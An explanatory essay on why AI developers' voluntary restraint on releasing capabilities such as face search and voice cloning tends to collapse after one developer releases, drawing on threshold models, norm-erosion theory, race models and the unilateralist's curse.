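# How voluntary restraint on releasing AI capabilities breaks down after one developer releases

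## Withholding, release and the threshold model

Voluntary restraint in AI is a developer's decision not to release a capability it already has, when no law requires this. A capability is something a system can do, such as naming a stranger from a photograph or copying a voice from a recording, whether or not the public can use it. Developers have held back face search, voice cloning, text and image generators, chatbots and, in 2026, models that are good at breaking into computer systems. In several of these cases, a developer later released the capability it had withheld, or something close to it, after another party had done so.

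When other developers follow the first with releases of their own, the first release may have changed what they regarded as acceptable. They may also have been going to release anyway, because the technology had become cheap, customers had started to leave, or safeguards had improved. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reviewed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found it unclear whether the new open releases would put pressure on companies that had stayed closed. The threshold model, which a sociologist developed using riots as the main example, makes the first explanation specific enough to test. It is also more compatible with the second explanation than one might expect.

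### Between secrecy and open weights

Withholding is rarely all or nothing. Solaiman sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. For a developer worried about misuse, the choices come down to roughly these:

- Keep the system secret, so that nobody outside a small group knows it exists.
- Publish a research paper, perhaps with samples, and keep the system. Google did this with its image generator Imagen, and DeepMind with its language model Gopher. Outsiders then see only what the developer picks (Solaiman mentions image samples limited to animals and human silhouettes).
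- Let in vetted partners, such as security researchers, on the developer's terms. OpenAI launched a programme called Trusted Access with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, after its evaluations had put the model in the company's "High" category, as *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) recounts.
- Offer access to anyone, free or paid, through a website or a programming interface (an API), with filters on what the system will do. OpenAI first released its language model GPT-3 through an API.
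- Publish the weights, meaning the model's trained parameters, so that anyone can run and alter it.

A staged release moves down this list over time, or from weaker versions of a system to stronger ones.

A developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it. A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, cut off an account, patch the safeguards or shut the model down. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) conclude that a developer loses all of these controls over each downloaded copy. The safeguards inside the model are also fragile. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests a middle course for the riskiest models, in which only credentialed researchers could download them, but Solaiman had already noted that a recipient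 can send the files to someone else.

But publishing a model's weights doesn't let everyone use it. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release from access, meaning whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use what is available. To run Llama 3.1 405B, one of the best open-weight models of early 2025, a user needed at least eight data-centre chips, which together cost about $200,000. A filtered chatbot on a website may well reach more people in its first week than an open-weight model this large.

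A threshold model treats each developer's decision to release as yes or no, so an analyst has to define which step counts as release before asking who followed whom. A company that sells filtered access to a voice cloner has released voice cloning but is still withholding the weights. If it did so in response to a rival's release of open weights, it followed the rival only part of the way.

Not all withholding comes from caution. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that hosted access protects a laboratory's subscription revenue, usage data and control of the platform, and that these benefits remain whether or not restriction improves security. A developer that cites danger may be right about it and also want the revenue. Until the first rival release, its conduct will look the same whether its motive is caution, revenue or both.

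### Granovetter's model

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) seeks to explain how two crowds with nearly identical preferences can behave in completely different ways. The model covers any choice between two options in which the costs and benefits to each person depend on how many others have already chosen each one. For example, as a riot grows, the police become less likely to arrest any one rioter. Each person has a threshold, which is the number or proportion of others who must join before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs for that person.

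An AI developer's threshold is the number or share of other developers that must have released before it will release. A developer with a threshold of zero will release even if no others have. If it releases while others that could release are still withholding, it is the first defector. The term implies no blame and no earlier agreement. A developer that had withheld and releases afterwards is a follower. A cascade is a chain of releases in which each one meets the next developer's threshold.

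Write F(x) for the share of developers whose threshold is x or less, and r(t) for the share that has released by the end of round t. In the following round, every developer whose threshold is no higher than r(t) will have released:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

When no developer has released, the first to do so are the share F(0) of developers whose threshold is zero. Their releases may meet another developer's threshold, that developer's release may meet a third's, and so on. The process ends when a round adds no new releases, at a share r for which r = F(r). More than one value of r can satisfy that equation, and a process that begins with no releases stops at the lowest.

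Now take ten developers. The table gives three versions of the same small industry, with thresholds as numbers of other developers.

| Thresholds | Total released after each round | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | all ten release |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1, 1 | one releases |
| 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10 | all ten release |

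In the first version, each release is just enough to trigger the next developer's. In the second, one developer is slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1. This raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6, but nobody is now willing to go second, so the chain stops at a single release. Granovetter's own example makes the same one-person change in a crowd of a hundred. He imagines newspapers describing a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second. A journalist covering the ten developers would presumably describe a reckless industry in the first version and a responsible one with a single rogue in the second, even though the two industries are almost the same.

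The third version starts from the second and lowers every positive threshold by one, as cheaper technology might do by making release worthwhile when fewer others have released. All ten developers release again, though none has become more tolerant of the capability. The first defector had already released before costs fell, and the other nine had held back. But the fall in costs would not have caused any releases by itself, because the chain starts only if one developer has a threshold of zero. So the first release and falling costs can both be necessary for restraint to break down.

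The restraint in the second version is also more fragile than it looks. If a second release happens for any reason, such as a leak or a copy by an outsider whom the others take seriously, the two developers with thresholds of 2 release too, and everyone else follows in turn. Ten releases was already a solution of r = F(r), but the chain could not reach it without that second release.

Granovetter found the same sensitivity when he replaced the artificial ladder of thresholds with a bell curve, for a crowd of 100 with an average threshold of 25. As the spread of the curve widens, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. He also calculated that if crowds of 100 were drawn at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common, just over half would end with one rioter or none. The same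 calculation for ten developers, drawn from an industry where thresholds of 0 to 9 are equally common, gives a 48 per cent chance that at most one releases. Among developers with the same general attitudes, one capability could therefore be widely released and another withheld by chance.

*Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2009) compares threshold models with models of contagion and social learning. In one variant, only a fraction of those ready to act do so in each period, which slows the process but doesn't change its end point. Similarly, after a rival's release meets a developer's threshold, the developer may still need months to finish testing and build a product. A long gap between two releases is therefore poor evidence that the first had no influence on the second.

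### Why another developer's release matters

A threshold is a summary, and it hides the reasons. Commey supposes that a private laboratory maximises π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm that follows (discounted over time) and χ is the share of that harm the laboratory bears itself. Add a cost S for sanctions, meaning anything a release costs the developer in lawsuits, fines, bad press, lost customers or staff protest, and let every term depend on k, the number of others who have already released:

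net benefit of releasing = π(k) − χJ(k) − S(k)

Here π(k) is how much more the developer would gain by releasing than by waiting, and J(k) is the harm its own release would add. The threshold is the smallest k that makes the whole expression positive. Strictly speaking, the threshold stays fixed as k rises towards it. But some releases do more than raise k by one. For convenience, we say that such a release lowers a developer's threshold, meaning that the developer now waits for fewer further releases than before. A release can do this in four ways.

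The first is that later developers face less blame, which is a fall in S. The first defector draws the bad press and perhaps the lawsuits, and the next developer can point to it as a precedent. Only this one of the four concerns social acceptability and so involves a norm, a shared expectation backed by disapproval or penalties. The effect can reverse: if a court or the public punishes the first defector hard, the others learn that release is riskier than they had thought. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, also objects to the idea of safety in numbers, observing that Tiananmen Square did not become safer as more people gathered there, since a government that can ignore a small protest cannot ignore a huge one. Legislators might likewise overlook one face-search engine but act against ten. Granovetter allowed for people who join a riot at 50 per cent participation and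 leave at 90 per cent for fear of reprisals, but conceded that the simple model no longer guarantees a stable outcome once such people are present.

Business lost by waiting enters the model through π. While every developer withholds, customers have nowhere else to go, so a developer loses little by waiting. Once a rival has a product on sale, each month of waiting loses money, even if the whole industry still thinks the rival behaved badly. Granovetter distinguishes thresholds from norms, so a developer can follow a release that it still regards as wrong. He cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom did not think it right to steal cars but stole them anyway because they would have lost status by hanging back.

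Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what is already possible with systems others have released. Once someone has released an equivalent system, J shrinks. Commey's central point is that withholding delays only people who cannot get the capability another way, and the delay may be short. The paper reports a July 2026 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models perform about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. How much J shrinks depends on the form of both releases. A rival's filtered, hosted product does little to reduce J for an open-weight release, because casual misusers who could not get past the rival's filters would gain nearly the full capability.

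Finally, the first release provides evidence about actual harm, which replaces some of the developers' guesswork about J with observation. A wave of fraud after the release ought to raise thresholds. A few months without incident ought to lower them somewhat, though probably by less than they do in practice, because such a period provides a fair amount of evidence about everyday misuse but very little about rare disasters. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) describes how developers treat deployment without incident as validation of both the model and the tests that cleared it.

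Political scientists arrived at a similar list when they asked why governments copy one another's economic policies. In their *Introduction* to a set of studies on the spread of liberalism, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett separate coercion, competition, learning and emulation. Competition corresponds to lost business, learning to evidence about harm, and emulation, loosely, to blame. Marginal risk has no obvious counterpart, since one country's tax cut does not make the next country's harmless. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reviewed the evidence and found strong support for competition and emulation, but judged that rational learning in the textbook sense requires more information and inference than governments can manage. These findings concern governments, so they are weak guidance on AI laboratories, but they give some reason to doubt a follower that says it changed its mind only because the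 first release showed that the harm was small.

The four routes should lead followers to behave differently. A developer that cares about blame would watch how the press and the courts treat the first defector, and would hesitate if the defector suffers for releasing, even if the defector's sales grow. One that cares about lost business would release when customers start switching to the rival. A developer that reasons from marginal risk would wait until a rival releases a true equivalent, then release in the same form, for example offering only filtered access if the rival did. A developer that is waiting for evidence would need time to collect it, so this motive is unlikely to explain a release two weeks after the rival's.

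### Whose release counts

So far every release has counted the same. Granovetter relaxes this assumption by counting friends twice. In his example, a person with a threshold of 50 per cent is in a crowd of 100, of whom 48 have joined the riot. Among strangers, this person would stay out. But if 20 of the crowd are friends and 15 of those friends have joined, the weighted count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and the person joins.

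Weighting can extend the chain in the second version of the ten developers, which stopped at one release. If the first defector is a respected laboratory, and one of the two developers with a threshold of 2 counts its release double, that developer releases too. Two have now released, so the other developer with a threshold of 2 follows, and the chain continues until all ten have released. Weighting can also stop a chain. In the first version, if the first defector is an obscure start-up and the developer with a threshold of 1 counts its release as half, that developer does not release, and the chain stops at one release instead of reaching all ten.

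Respected developers that keep withholding may also influence whether others release. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) distinguish absolute thresholds, which depend only on how many have acted, from relative thresholds, for which those who have not acted count against acting. Suppose a developer watches nine others and will release once a quarter of them have. If two have released, the share is 22 per cent, so it waits. If those two are peers who count double, the share is 4 out of 11, or 36 per cent, and it releases. If the two double-weight peers are instead among the seven still withholding, the share is 2 out of 11, or 18 per cent, which is further from the threshold than when all nine count equally.

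There is little reason to think that prestige usually sets off cascades. Granovetter's collaborator simulated crowds of 100 with friendships scattered through them. Under most settings, the crowd that would have rioted in full without those friendships most often ended with one rioter. The crowd in which no one had a threshold of 1 rarely got beyond five or ten rioters. Giving someone's action extra weight completes a chain only if the weight falls exactly where the gap in thresholds is.

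How much weight a developer gives to another's release should also depend on its motive for withholding, and historians can look for this difference. If the developer fears blame, the other's reputation matters a great deal, because a release by a respected laboratory is a much better excuse than one by an unknown start-up. If it fears losing business, the weight should depend on how many customers the rival can reach. If it is concerned about marginal risk, reputation is irrelevant, because an anonymous upload of model weights changes what a criminal can do just as much as a famous laboratory's release of the same files would.

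### Small groups and odd decisions

Granovetter's people never act out of character. Each waits for exactly the right number of others, forever if need be. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this rule with a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

T is a member's threshold and L is the share of the group already active, both in per cent. The probability of acting is one half when L equals T. It rises towards one as L goes above T and falls towards zero as L goes below it, and m sets how sharp this change is. At m = 0.2, the main setting, members went against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. They could also drop out after joining.

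Noise in individual behavior made the outcome more predictable in simulated groups of 100. The simulations drew thresholds from the bell curve at Granovetter's tipping point, with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. Without noise, about a quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone and the rest failed, depending on small chance differences in membership. With noise, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined despite a gap between their threshold and the number already participating. Groups of 1,000 needed only ten rounds.

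Noise did little to narrow the spread of outcomes between groups of ten, which after 100 rounds was 21 percentage points with noise and 27 without. The number of developers able to build a frontier capability is usually closer to ten than to 1,000, so their collective behaviour is likely to stay hard to forecast, even for someone who knows roughly how cautious each one is.

Noise can also produce a first mover when a group lacks one, which Macy and Evtushenko call spontaneous instigation. In their simulations, it started cascades that would otherwise have failed and never stopped one that would have succeeded. They tentatively suggest that a surprising cascade is more likely to result from one member's odd decision, while a surprising failure is more likely to result from the make-up of the group.

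Macy and Evtushenko had to let members drop out of their model because otherwise random errors accumulate until everyone is active. That assumption fits hosted products, which a developer can withdraw, but not open weights, which can't be recalled. In the earlier example, ten developers are stuck at one release. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the nine holdouts has an independent 3 per cent chance per quarter of publishing its weights for reasons of its own, such as a new chief executive or a careless employee. The chance that at least one does so is 24 per cent in the first quarter and about two in three within a year, and in that example one more release brings all the others. Restraint that depends on every holdout may therefore not last long, even when nobody's views change.

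### How to tell what a threshold was

One objection to the threshold model is that thresholds are inferred in hindsight. A developer that releases after one rival is said to have a threshold of 1, and one that waits for three rivals a threshold of 3, so no sequence of events could count against the model. Granovetter called reading thresholds off the order of adoption "tautological". Slee makes a similar point against theories of revolution that rely on citizens' hidden discontent, since before the uprising nobody can tell a nation hiding its discontent from a contented one. It is equally hard to tell a laboratory waiting for another to release first from one that would never release, until one developer releases.

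The threshold model can fail when people act at the same time because of a shared outside cause. Granovetter borrows an example from Max Weber, in which people in the street put up their umbrellas at about the same time because it has started to rain, not because others have done so. He says that if most thresholds are at zero or 100 per cent, behaviour does not depend on what others do and the model is of little interest. For any developer that releases after another, one therefore has to ask whether it would have released at about the same date if nobody else had.

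Even where developers respond to each other, the order of release tends to overstate their thresholds. *The Opacity Problem in Social Contagion* (Berry, Cameron and colleagues, 2017) gives the simplest case. Of three people, one has a threshold of 0 and two have a threshold of 1. One of those two must go last, and by then two others have acted, so a naive observer records a threshold of 2. The error is common in real data. Berry and colleagues followed 50 hashtags among 3.2 million Twitter users and found that about a fifth of adoptions left the threshold uncertain. For two in five hashtags, how the analyst handled that uncertainty reversed the conclusion about whether peers encouraged adoption at all. The delay that Young describes increases the overstatement, because others release while a developer is preparing its own product.

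Berry and colleagues' remedy is to record the occasions when someone considered acting and did not. Suppose a developer considered releasing after one rival had done so, declined, and then released after a second. If its circumstances were otherwise the same, its threshold was 2. If its last recorded refusal came before any rival had released and its own release came after four had, its threshold could be anything from 1 to 4. Dated refusals are therefore more useful for measuring thresholds than any number of release dates. But Berry and colleagues assume that peers drive the decision and that thresholds stay constant between the refusal and the release. A fall in costs during that time would make the measurement unreliable.

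Another approach is to predict thresholds from something other than the behaviour they should explain. Granovetter reports that David Dozier tested this on the adoption of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier estimated how women's thresholds varied with their characteristics in 18 villages, then forecast the outcome in the other five. His forecasts were far better than those from ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. Some of the characteristics, however, could not have been measured beforehand. One might similarly estimate an AI company's caution from its response to earlier capabilities and forecast its response to the next. But there are few such companies, and Granovetter warns that thresholds belong to a particular situation, so a company that is cautious about face search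 may be bold about chatbots. Young's alternative, which distinguishes mechanisms by the shape of the adoption curve, assumes a large population and is therefore poorly suited to a handful of laboratories.

The remaining evidence is mostly in documents. A policy written before the first release that makes a rival's release the condition for the company's own is close to a stated threshold. Minutes or emails from the time can show that a rival's launch reopened a decision, and which of the four reasons people gave. A launch plan dated before the first defector's release is evidence against a threshold, because it suggests the company had already decided to release without waiting for a rival.

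## How norms collapse, and other explanations of the same pattern

One release can prompt another in four ways, but only one of them, a fall in blame, involves a norm. A developer that follows a rival to protect its sales, or because the harm is already done, may never have thought anyone expected it to hold back. So one has to ask whether a norm of restraint existed before asking whether it collapsed.

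### What makes restraint a norm

Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, gives a demanding definition of a social norm. A rule is a norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it provided they believe both that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others think they ought to follow it (a normative expectation). For some people, the second belief matters only if the others might punish a breach. Someone who loses either belief no longer wants to follow the rule.

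Much voluntary restraint is not a norm by this test. Bicchieri contrasts norms with brushing one's teeth, which people do whether or not others do. Similarly, if ten laboratories each conclude from their own tests that a voice cloner is too dangerous to release, they behave alike without following a norm, and a rival's release gives them no reason to think that the rules have changed.

A norm can also exist while nobody follows it, provided enough people would follow it if they expected others to. A wave of releases therefore doesn't prove that a norm of restraint no longer exists. The developers may simply have stopped expecting each other to hold back, and they might withhold the next capability if they expected restraint from each other again.

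The first release damages the empirical expectation immediately, because everyone can see that one developer has stopped complying. Whether it also damages the normative expectation depends on how staff, customers and other laboratories react. If they condemn the release, the remaining developers still know what people expect of them. If hardly anyone objects, those developers learn that disapproval was weaker than they had thought.

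Laboratories may have misjudged one another for years, each privately willing to release a capability but overestimating how much the others would mind. Bicchieri cites a similar mistake among landlords interviewed in Oregon in the early 1970s. All of them said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would.

### How a norm spreads

The best-known model of norm change comes from the study of states. *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) divides the process into three stages. In the first, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass of governments to adopt a norm. In the second, the norm cascade, other governments adopt it quickly and without much pressure at home, to gain legitimacy, to conform or to be well regarded. In the third, internalisation, compliance becomes so automatic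 that people stop debating the norm.

Women's suffrage followed this course. Twenty states adopted it between the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 and 1930, and about 48 more did in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink conclude that tipping rarely occurs before about a third of states have adopted a norm. They add that some states are critical because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain produced land mines, so their support for a ban in 1997 mattered more than support from a country that had none.

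A third of ten developers would be three or four, but the one-third figure applies poorly to AI because almost every developer able to release a capability is critical to restraint. The land-mine norm spread even though the United States stayed out of the treaty, and a ban that covers most countries still protects people in those countries. But if one developer sells face search to everyone, the public has access to it even if nine others withhold it.

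Finnemore and Sikkink borrowed the term "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whose account also covers the abandonment of old norms. In *Social Norms and Social Roles* (1996), Sunstein treats a norm as a kind of tax on behaviour, in the form of shame and lost reputation. When the tax falls a little, a few people break the norm openly, which lowers the tax for the next few. Sunstein calls this a norm bandwagon. It ends at a tipping point, after which people who keep to the old norm are the ones who face disapproval. A norm cascade is the rapid shift to the new norm.

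Historians can look for evidence of this last step. If restraint collapsed fully, critics should have faulted developers that kept withholding capabilities, perhaps as hoarders or paternalists. If blame for releasing only faded, the change was smaller than a norm cascade in Sunstein's sense.

Sunstein thinks such shifts can be sudden because people often comply with norms they don't much believe in. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, turns this idea into a model of revolution. Each person has a private preference x, between 0 for complete support of the government and 1 for complete support of the opposition, but must side with one of them in public. Taking a side brings social rewards that grow with the share of people already on it. It also has a cost in integrity, which grows with the distance between the public position and x. If S is the share that the person expects to side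 with the opposition, he or she joins it when

R₁(S) + N(x) > R₀(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

where R₁ and R₀ are the social rewards on each side and N is the satisfaction of being true to oneself. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic easy, that all of these rise in straight lines at the same rate. The condition then reduces to S > 1 − x. Someone with a private preference of 0.9 joins once more than a tenth of society is expected to, and someone at 0.6 waits for 40 per cent. If opinion sours and the second person moves to 0.7, the threshold drops to 30 per cent, but nothing changes in public.

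That is why Kuran expects revolutions to surprise even those with the best information. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study judged the Shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest. Afterwards the revolution looked inevitable, because it had exposed hidden grievances that made it easy to explain. A year after restraint on AI releases ends, its collapse could easily look inevitable too, because everyone will be able to list pressures that appear to explain it.

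It is less clear how far a company can hide a preference, because it contains factions and its position may be only the result of an argument between them. Slee approvingly quotes a similar doubt about Libya, where it seems slightly absurd to ask whether people who had obeyed Gaddafi had privately supported him. Internal documents from before the first release can help to show whether a company was hiding a preference. Sunstein (2020) points out in *Growing Outrage* that when a norm weakens, some people voice feelings they had suppressed and others voice feelings they never had before. An executive who says after a rival's launch that the company always wanted to release could belong to either group.

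### Do norms die the way they spread?

Finnemore and Sikkink's life cycle of norms ends at internalisation. In *Death to Norms* (2012), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Charli Carpenter remarked that scholars had given far more attention to how norms begin than to how they collapse. Some have since proposed erosion cascades, which are roughly the same process in reverse, but they disagree about the trigger. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2013), one group of researchers traces erosion to unpunished breaches, and another to challengers who attack the norm in public debate.

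The reversal fails in one important respect, because breaking a norm can strengthen it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann give the example that torture by the United States might reinforce the ban on torture if the US government defends it as an exception or other states condemn it. They distinguish disputes over how a norm applies from disputes over whether it is valid. Arguments about applying the "responsibility to protect", the principle that states should act against mass atrocities, helped clarify it. Arguments about the whaling ban also began with how to apply it, but they turned into attacks on the ban itself and weakened it. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm to be eroding when breaches are widespread and people no longer describe them as breaches.

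So the first defector's public explanation of its release matters. A developer that releases a voice cloner and says its consent checks make this case different is disputing whether the norm applies, while one that says voice cloning never warranted any caution is attacking the norm itself. Carpenter draws a similar line between denying that a norm applies and breaking it while trying to hide the violation, and suspects that activists do harm when they force a government to defend its conduct openly. Unlike torture by a government, the release of a public product can hardly be kept secret, so nearly every release comes with some public defence.

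The effect of a violation on a norm also depends on how others respond. Lesch (2023), in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development*, argues that the norm against torture developed through the way international institutions judged violations of it. No comparable body exists for voluntary restraint in AI. Courts can rule on privacy or fraud, but a ruling that a release was lawful does not address whether it was responsible, and rivals may well take the ruling as permission.

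Norms that weaken do not always disappear. *Norm challenges and norm death* (Panke and Petersohn, 2016) finds that a norm is most likely to be abolished when it is precise, its challengers are stronger than its defenders and circumstances have changed. States tend to reinterpret a vague norm instead. "Release responsibly" is very vague, so developers would probably keep the phrase and change what it requires, from withholding a system to releasing it with filters. That would also fit what Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, describe as a challenge at the edges of a norm rather than a direct challenge.

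In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) re-examine four norms that others had pronounced dead or dying: those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring formal declarations of war. They argue that all four had been modified, replaced or made obsolete rather than simply dying. They think researchers rely too much on compliance to judge whether a norm has died, because compliance rises and falls while a norm survives.

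Percy and Sandholtz's argument is a fair warning against announcing a collapse after two or three releases, but a weaker reason to expect restraint in AI to recover. They explain the resilience of norms by their place in larger normative structures. The rules of war are supported by many such structures, while an understanding among a handful of companies about a two-year-old capability has few. Their standard for a norm's death is also extreme, since they count a norm as alive if it survives in any form. If a norm once kept a face-search engine off the market and now requires only a line in its terms of use, they would count it as modified, even though it no longer protects the people whose faces the engine finds.

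The model of how norms spread is therefore only a partial guide to how they collapse. Its critical mass of a third and its assumption that change needs a long campaign do not carry over. Specialists have not agreed on a replacement. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025) report in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* that assessments of a norm's robustness vary widely with the theory used and often contradict each other.

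### Experiments on tipping and erosion

Experiments can separate causes that occur together in historical cases. Sunstein describes one in which the psychologist Robert Cialdini put flyers under the windscreen wipers of parked cars. Before reaching their cars, some drivers saw a person pick up a fast-food bag from the street and put it in a bin. Almost none of those drivers who noticed the flyer threw it on the ground, compared with more than a third of drivers who hadn't seen the bag picked up. Nobody had threatened or rewarded the drivers, and the norm against littering was the same for both groups, but only the first group had just seen someone act on it.

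*Experimental Evidence for Tipping Points in Social Convention* (Centola et al., 2018) measured how large a minority has to be to overturn an established practice. The researchers recruited 194 people online and put them into ten groups. In each round, two members of a group saw a picture of a face and each proposed a name for it, earning a small payment if the names matched. After a group had settled on one name, the researchers added confederates who always used another and made up roughly 15 to 35 per cent of the group. Minorities of about a quarter or more won over most of their group, while smaller ones failed. In one case, a minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than one that failed.

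Bicchieri, Dimant, Gächter and Nosenzo (2022) studied erosion more directly in *Social Proximity and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*. Participants repeatedly chose whether to follow a norm of pro-social behaviour after seeing what others had done, and could not punish one another. When they didn't know of anything they had in common with the people they observed, compliance fell quickly, because they copied violations and ignored compliance. When they knew they had something in common, they copied compliance as well as violations, and the decline stopped.

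The first of these two conditions suggests that norms are easier to lose than to build, since only bad examples influence others. This is hard to reconcile with the littering experiment, in which a good example worked on strangers. One possible reason for the difference is that picking up someone else's rubbish is more striking than not dropping one's own. A laboratory that withholds a system and says nothing resembles the driver who keeps the flyer, and may have less influence than one that announces what it has built and why it won't release it.

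Centola's figure of a quarter can't be applied literally to a few large companies, where it would mean three defectors out of ten developers, rounding up. In the naming game, nobody lost anything by giving up the old name, and nobody thought the new one improper.

Withholding a capability costs a developer revenue every month, so fewer defectors might be enough to break the norm. But companies have boards, lawyers and months to decide, and Slee complains that cascade models treat such institutions as marginal.

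The result on social proximity probably transfers better. Leading laboratories watch each other closely and hire each other's staff, so a holdout's example may influence them. They may not feel as close to an unknown start-up, but going by the experiment, they could still copy its violation. The direction of these findings is more trustworthy than the numbers, which come from individuals playing for small sums.

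### A shared cause

The developers may not have influenced each other. They read the same research, rent the same kinds of chips and recruit from the same pool of engineers, so release becomes attractive to all of them at around the same time, much as people in Max Weber's example all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain.

Falling costs could produce the same pattern even if no developer knew the others existed. Suppose each developer releases a capability once the cost of offering it to the public falls below what release is worth to that developer, and that this cost halves every year. A developer that values release 25 per cent less than another would release log₂(1/0.75) years later, or about five months. Years of restraint would then end in a cluster of launches, with a clear leader and apparent followers. Better safeguards would have the same effect. If a new filter makes image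 generators much harder to misuse, every developer that was waiting for such a filter can release.

A developer withholding a capability has already paid to build it, so falling costs must lead to its release in some way other than making it affordable to build. They may make the system cheap enough to run for millions of users, which is a common cause that can lead developers to release independently of one another. They may also bring the capability within reach of outsiders, so that withholding it begins to look pointless. In that case, the developer is responding to releases it expects from others, and its decision is not independent of theirs.

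### A race without a norm

In a race account, developers do respond to each other, but only because they fear losing the market. The usual model is the prisoner's dilemma. In Bicchieri's version, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. If cooperating means withholding, each developer does better by releasing, whatever its rival does. The model therefore can't explain why either developer withheld in the first place.

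The account becomes far stronger with one small change, making a lone release worth 2 instead of 4, perhaps because an unreliable product would endanger the developer's existing business. Each developer now does best by matching the other, withholding if the other withholds (3 rather than 2) and releasing if the other releases (1 rather than 0). Both can hold back for years without feeling obliged to. Then a start-up with no existing business releases, and the established developers follow within months. All of them may sincerely say they would have preferred to wait.

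Bicchieri's norm follower is in nearly the same position. Such a player likes mutual cooperation best, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and likes cooperating alone least. Here too, restraint is stable while both expect it and collapses when one stops. We therefore can't tell a norm from a race by the order of releases. We could tell them apart if a developer passed up a release that would have been profitable even if it acted alone, because a norm follower might do that but a company concerned only with its market would not.

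### Why someone goes first

Norms, races and falling costs explain why other developers follow better than they explain why the first one defects. The unilateralist's curse explains the first defection. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne form of HIV. Most think that publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the others can no longer keep it secret.

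The argument needs no recklessness or greed. Suppose that releasing a capability would do more harm than good, and that each developer estimates the balance honestly but with some error. Whoever makes the largest error in the optimistic direction decides for everyone. If each of n developers independently has a probability p of wrongly concluding that release is worthwhile, the chance of at least one release is

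1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of deciding to release, the chance that at least one does is 5 per cent with one developer, 23 per cent with five, 40 per cent with ten and 64 per cent with twenty. With ten developers, a rule that six must agree before anyone releases would cut the chance of a release to about three in a million.

Developers share test methods and read the same studies, so their judgments are not fully independent and they will tend to be wrong together. The true chance that at least one of ten misjudges would therefore lie between 5 and 40 per cent. The argument also assumes that the release is a mistake. If it would do good, the first defector may have judged correctly while the rest were too cautious.

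Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a developer considering a release treat other developers' restraint as evidence. If it thinks the release is safe but nine capable rivals have declined to make it, it should doubt its own estimate. This advice works only if the rivals held back because of the danger. If they were protecting an existing business, their restraint is weak evidence of risk.

The unilateralist's curse is a poor explanation of what happens after the first release. If ten developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of releasing, the chance that four or more release is roughly one in a thousand. Even when at least one releases, the average number of releases is only about 1.25. When four of ten release, something besides independent error is causing it, whether that is a norm giving way, a race or a cause that acts on all of them.

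### What each account predicts

The unilateralist's curse concerns the first release and the other accounts mostly concern later ones, so a single case can fit two accounts. The accounts differ on four points that can be tested.

| Account | Timing | Stated reasons | First defector | If the first defector is punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm collapse | Followers wait to see the reaction, then release in quick succession | Precedent; early releases come with excuses and later ones without | A developer that depends little on its peers' approval | Others hold back |
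| Common cause | Dates track costs or safeguards; some launch plans predate the first release | Readiness, cost, better safeguards | Whichever developer found release worthwhile slightly sooner | Plans hardly change, unless the penalty threatens everyone |
| Race | Followers move when customers do, even with unfinished products | Competition, more often in private than in public | A developer with little existing business to lose | Others follow anyway if it keeps its customers |
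| Unilateralist's curse | A first release is likelier with more able developers; no wave need follow | Sincere belief that the risk is small | The most optimistic judge of the risk | Others' estimates of harm stay the same |

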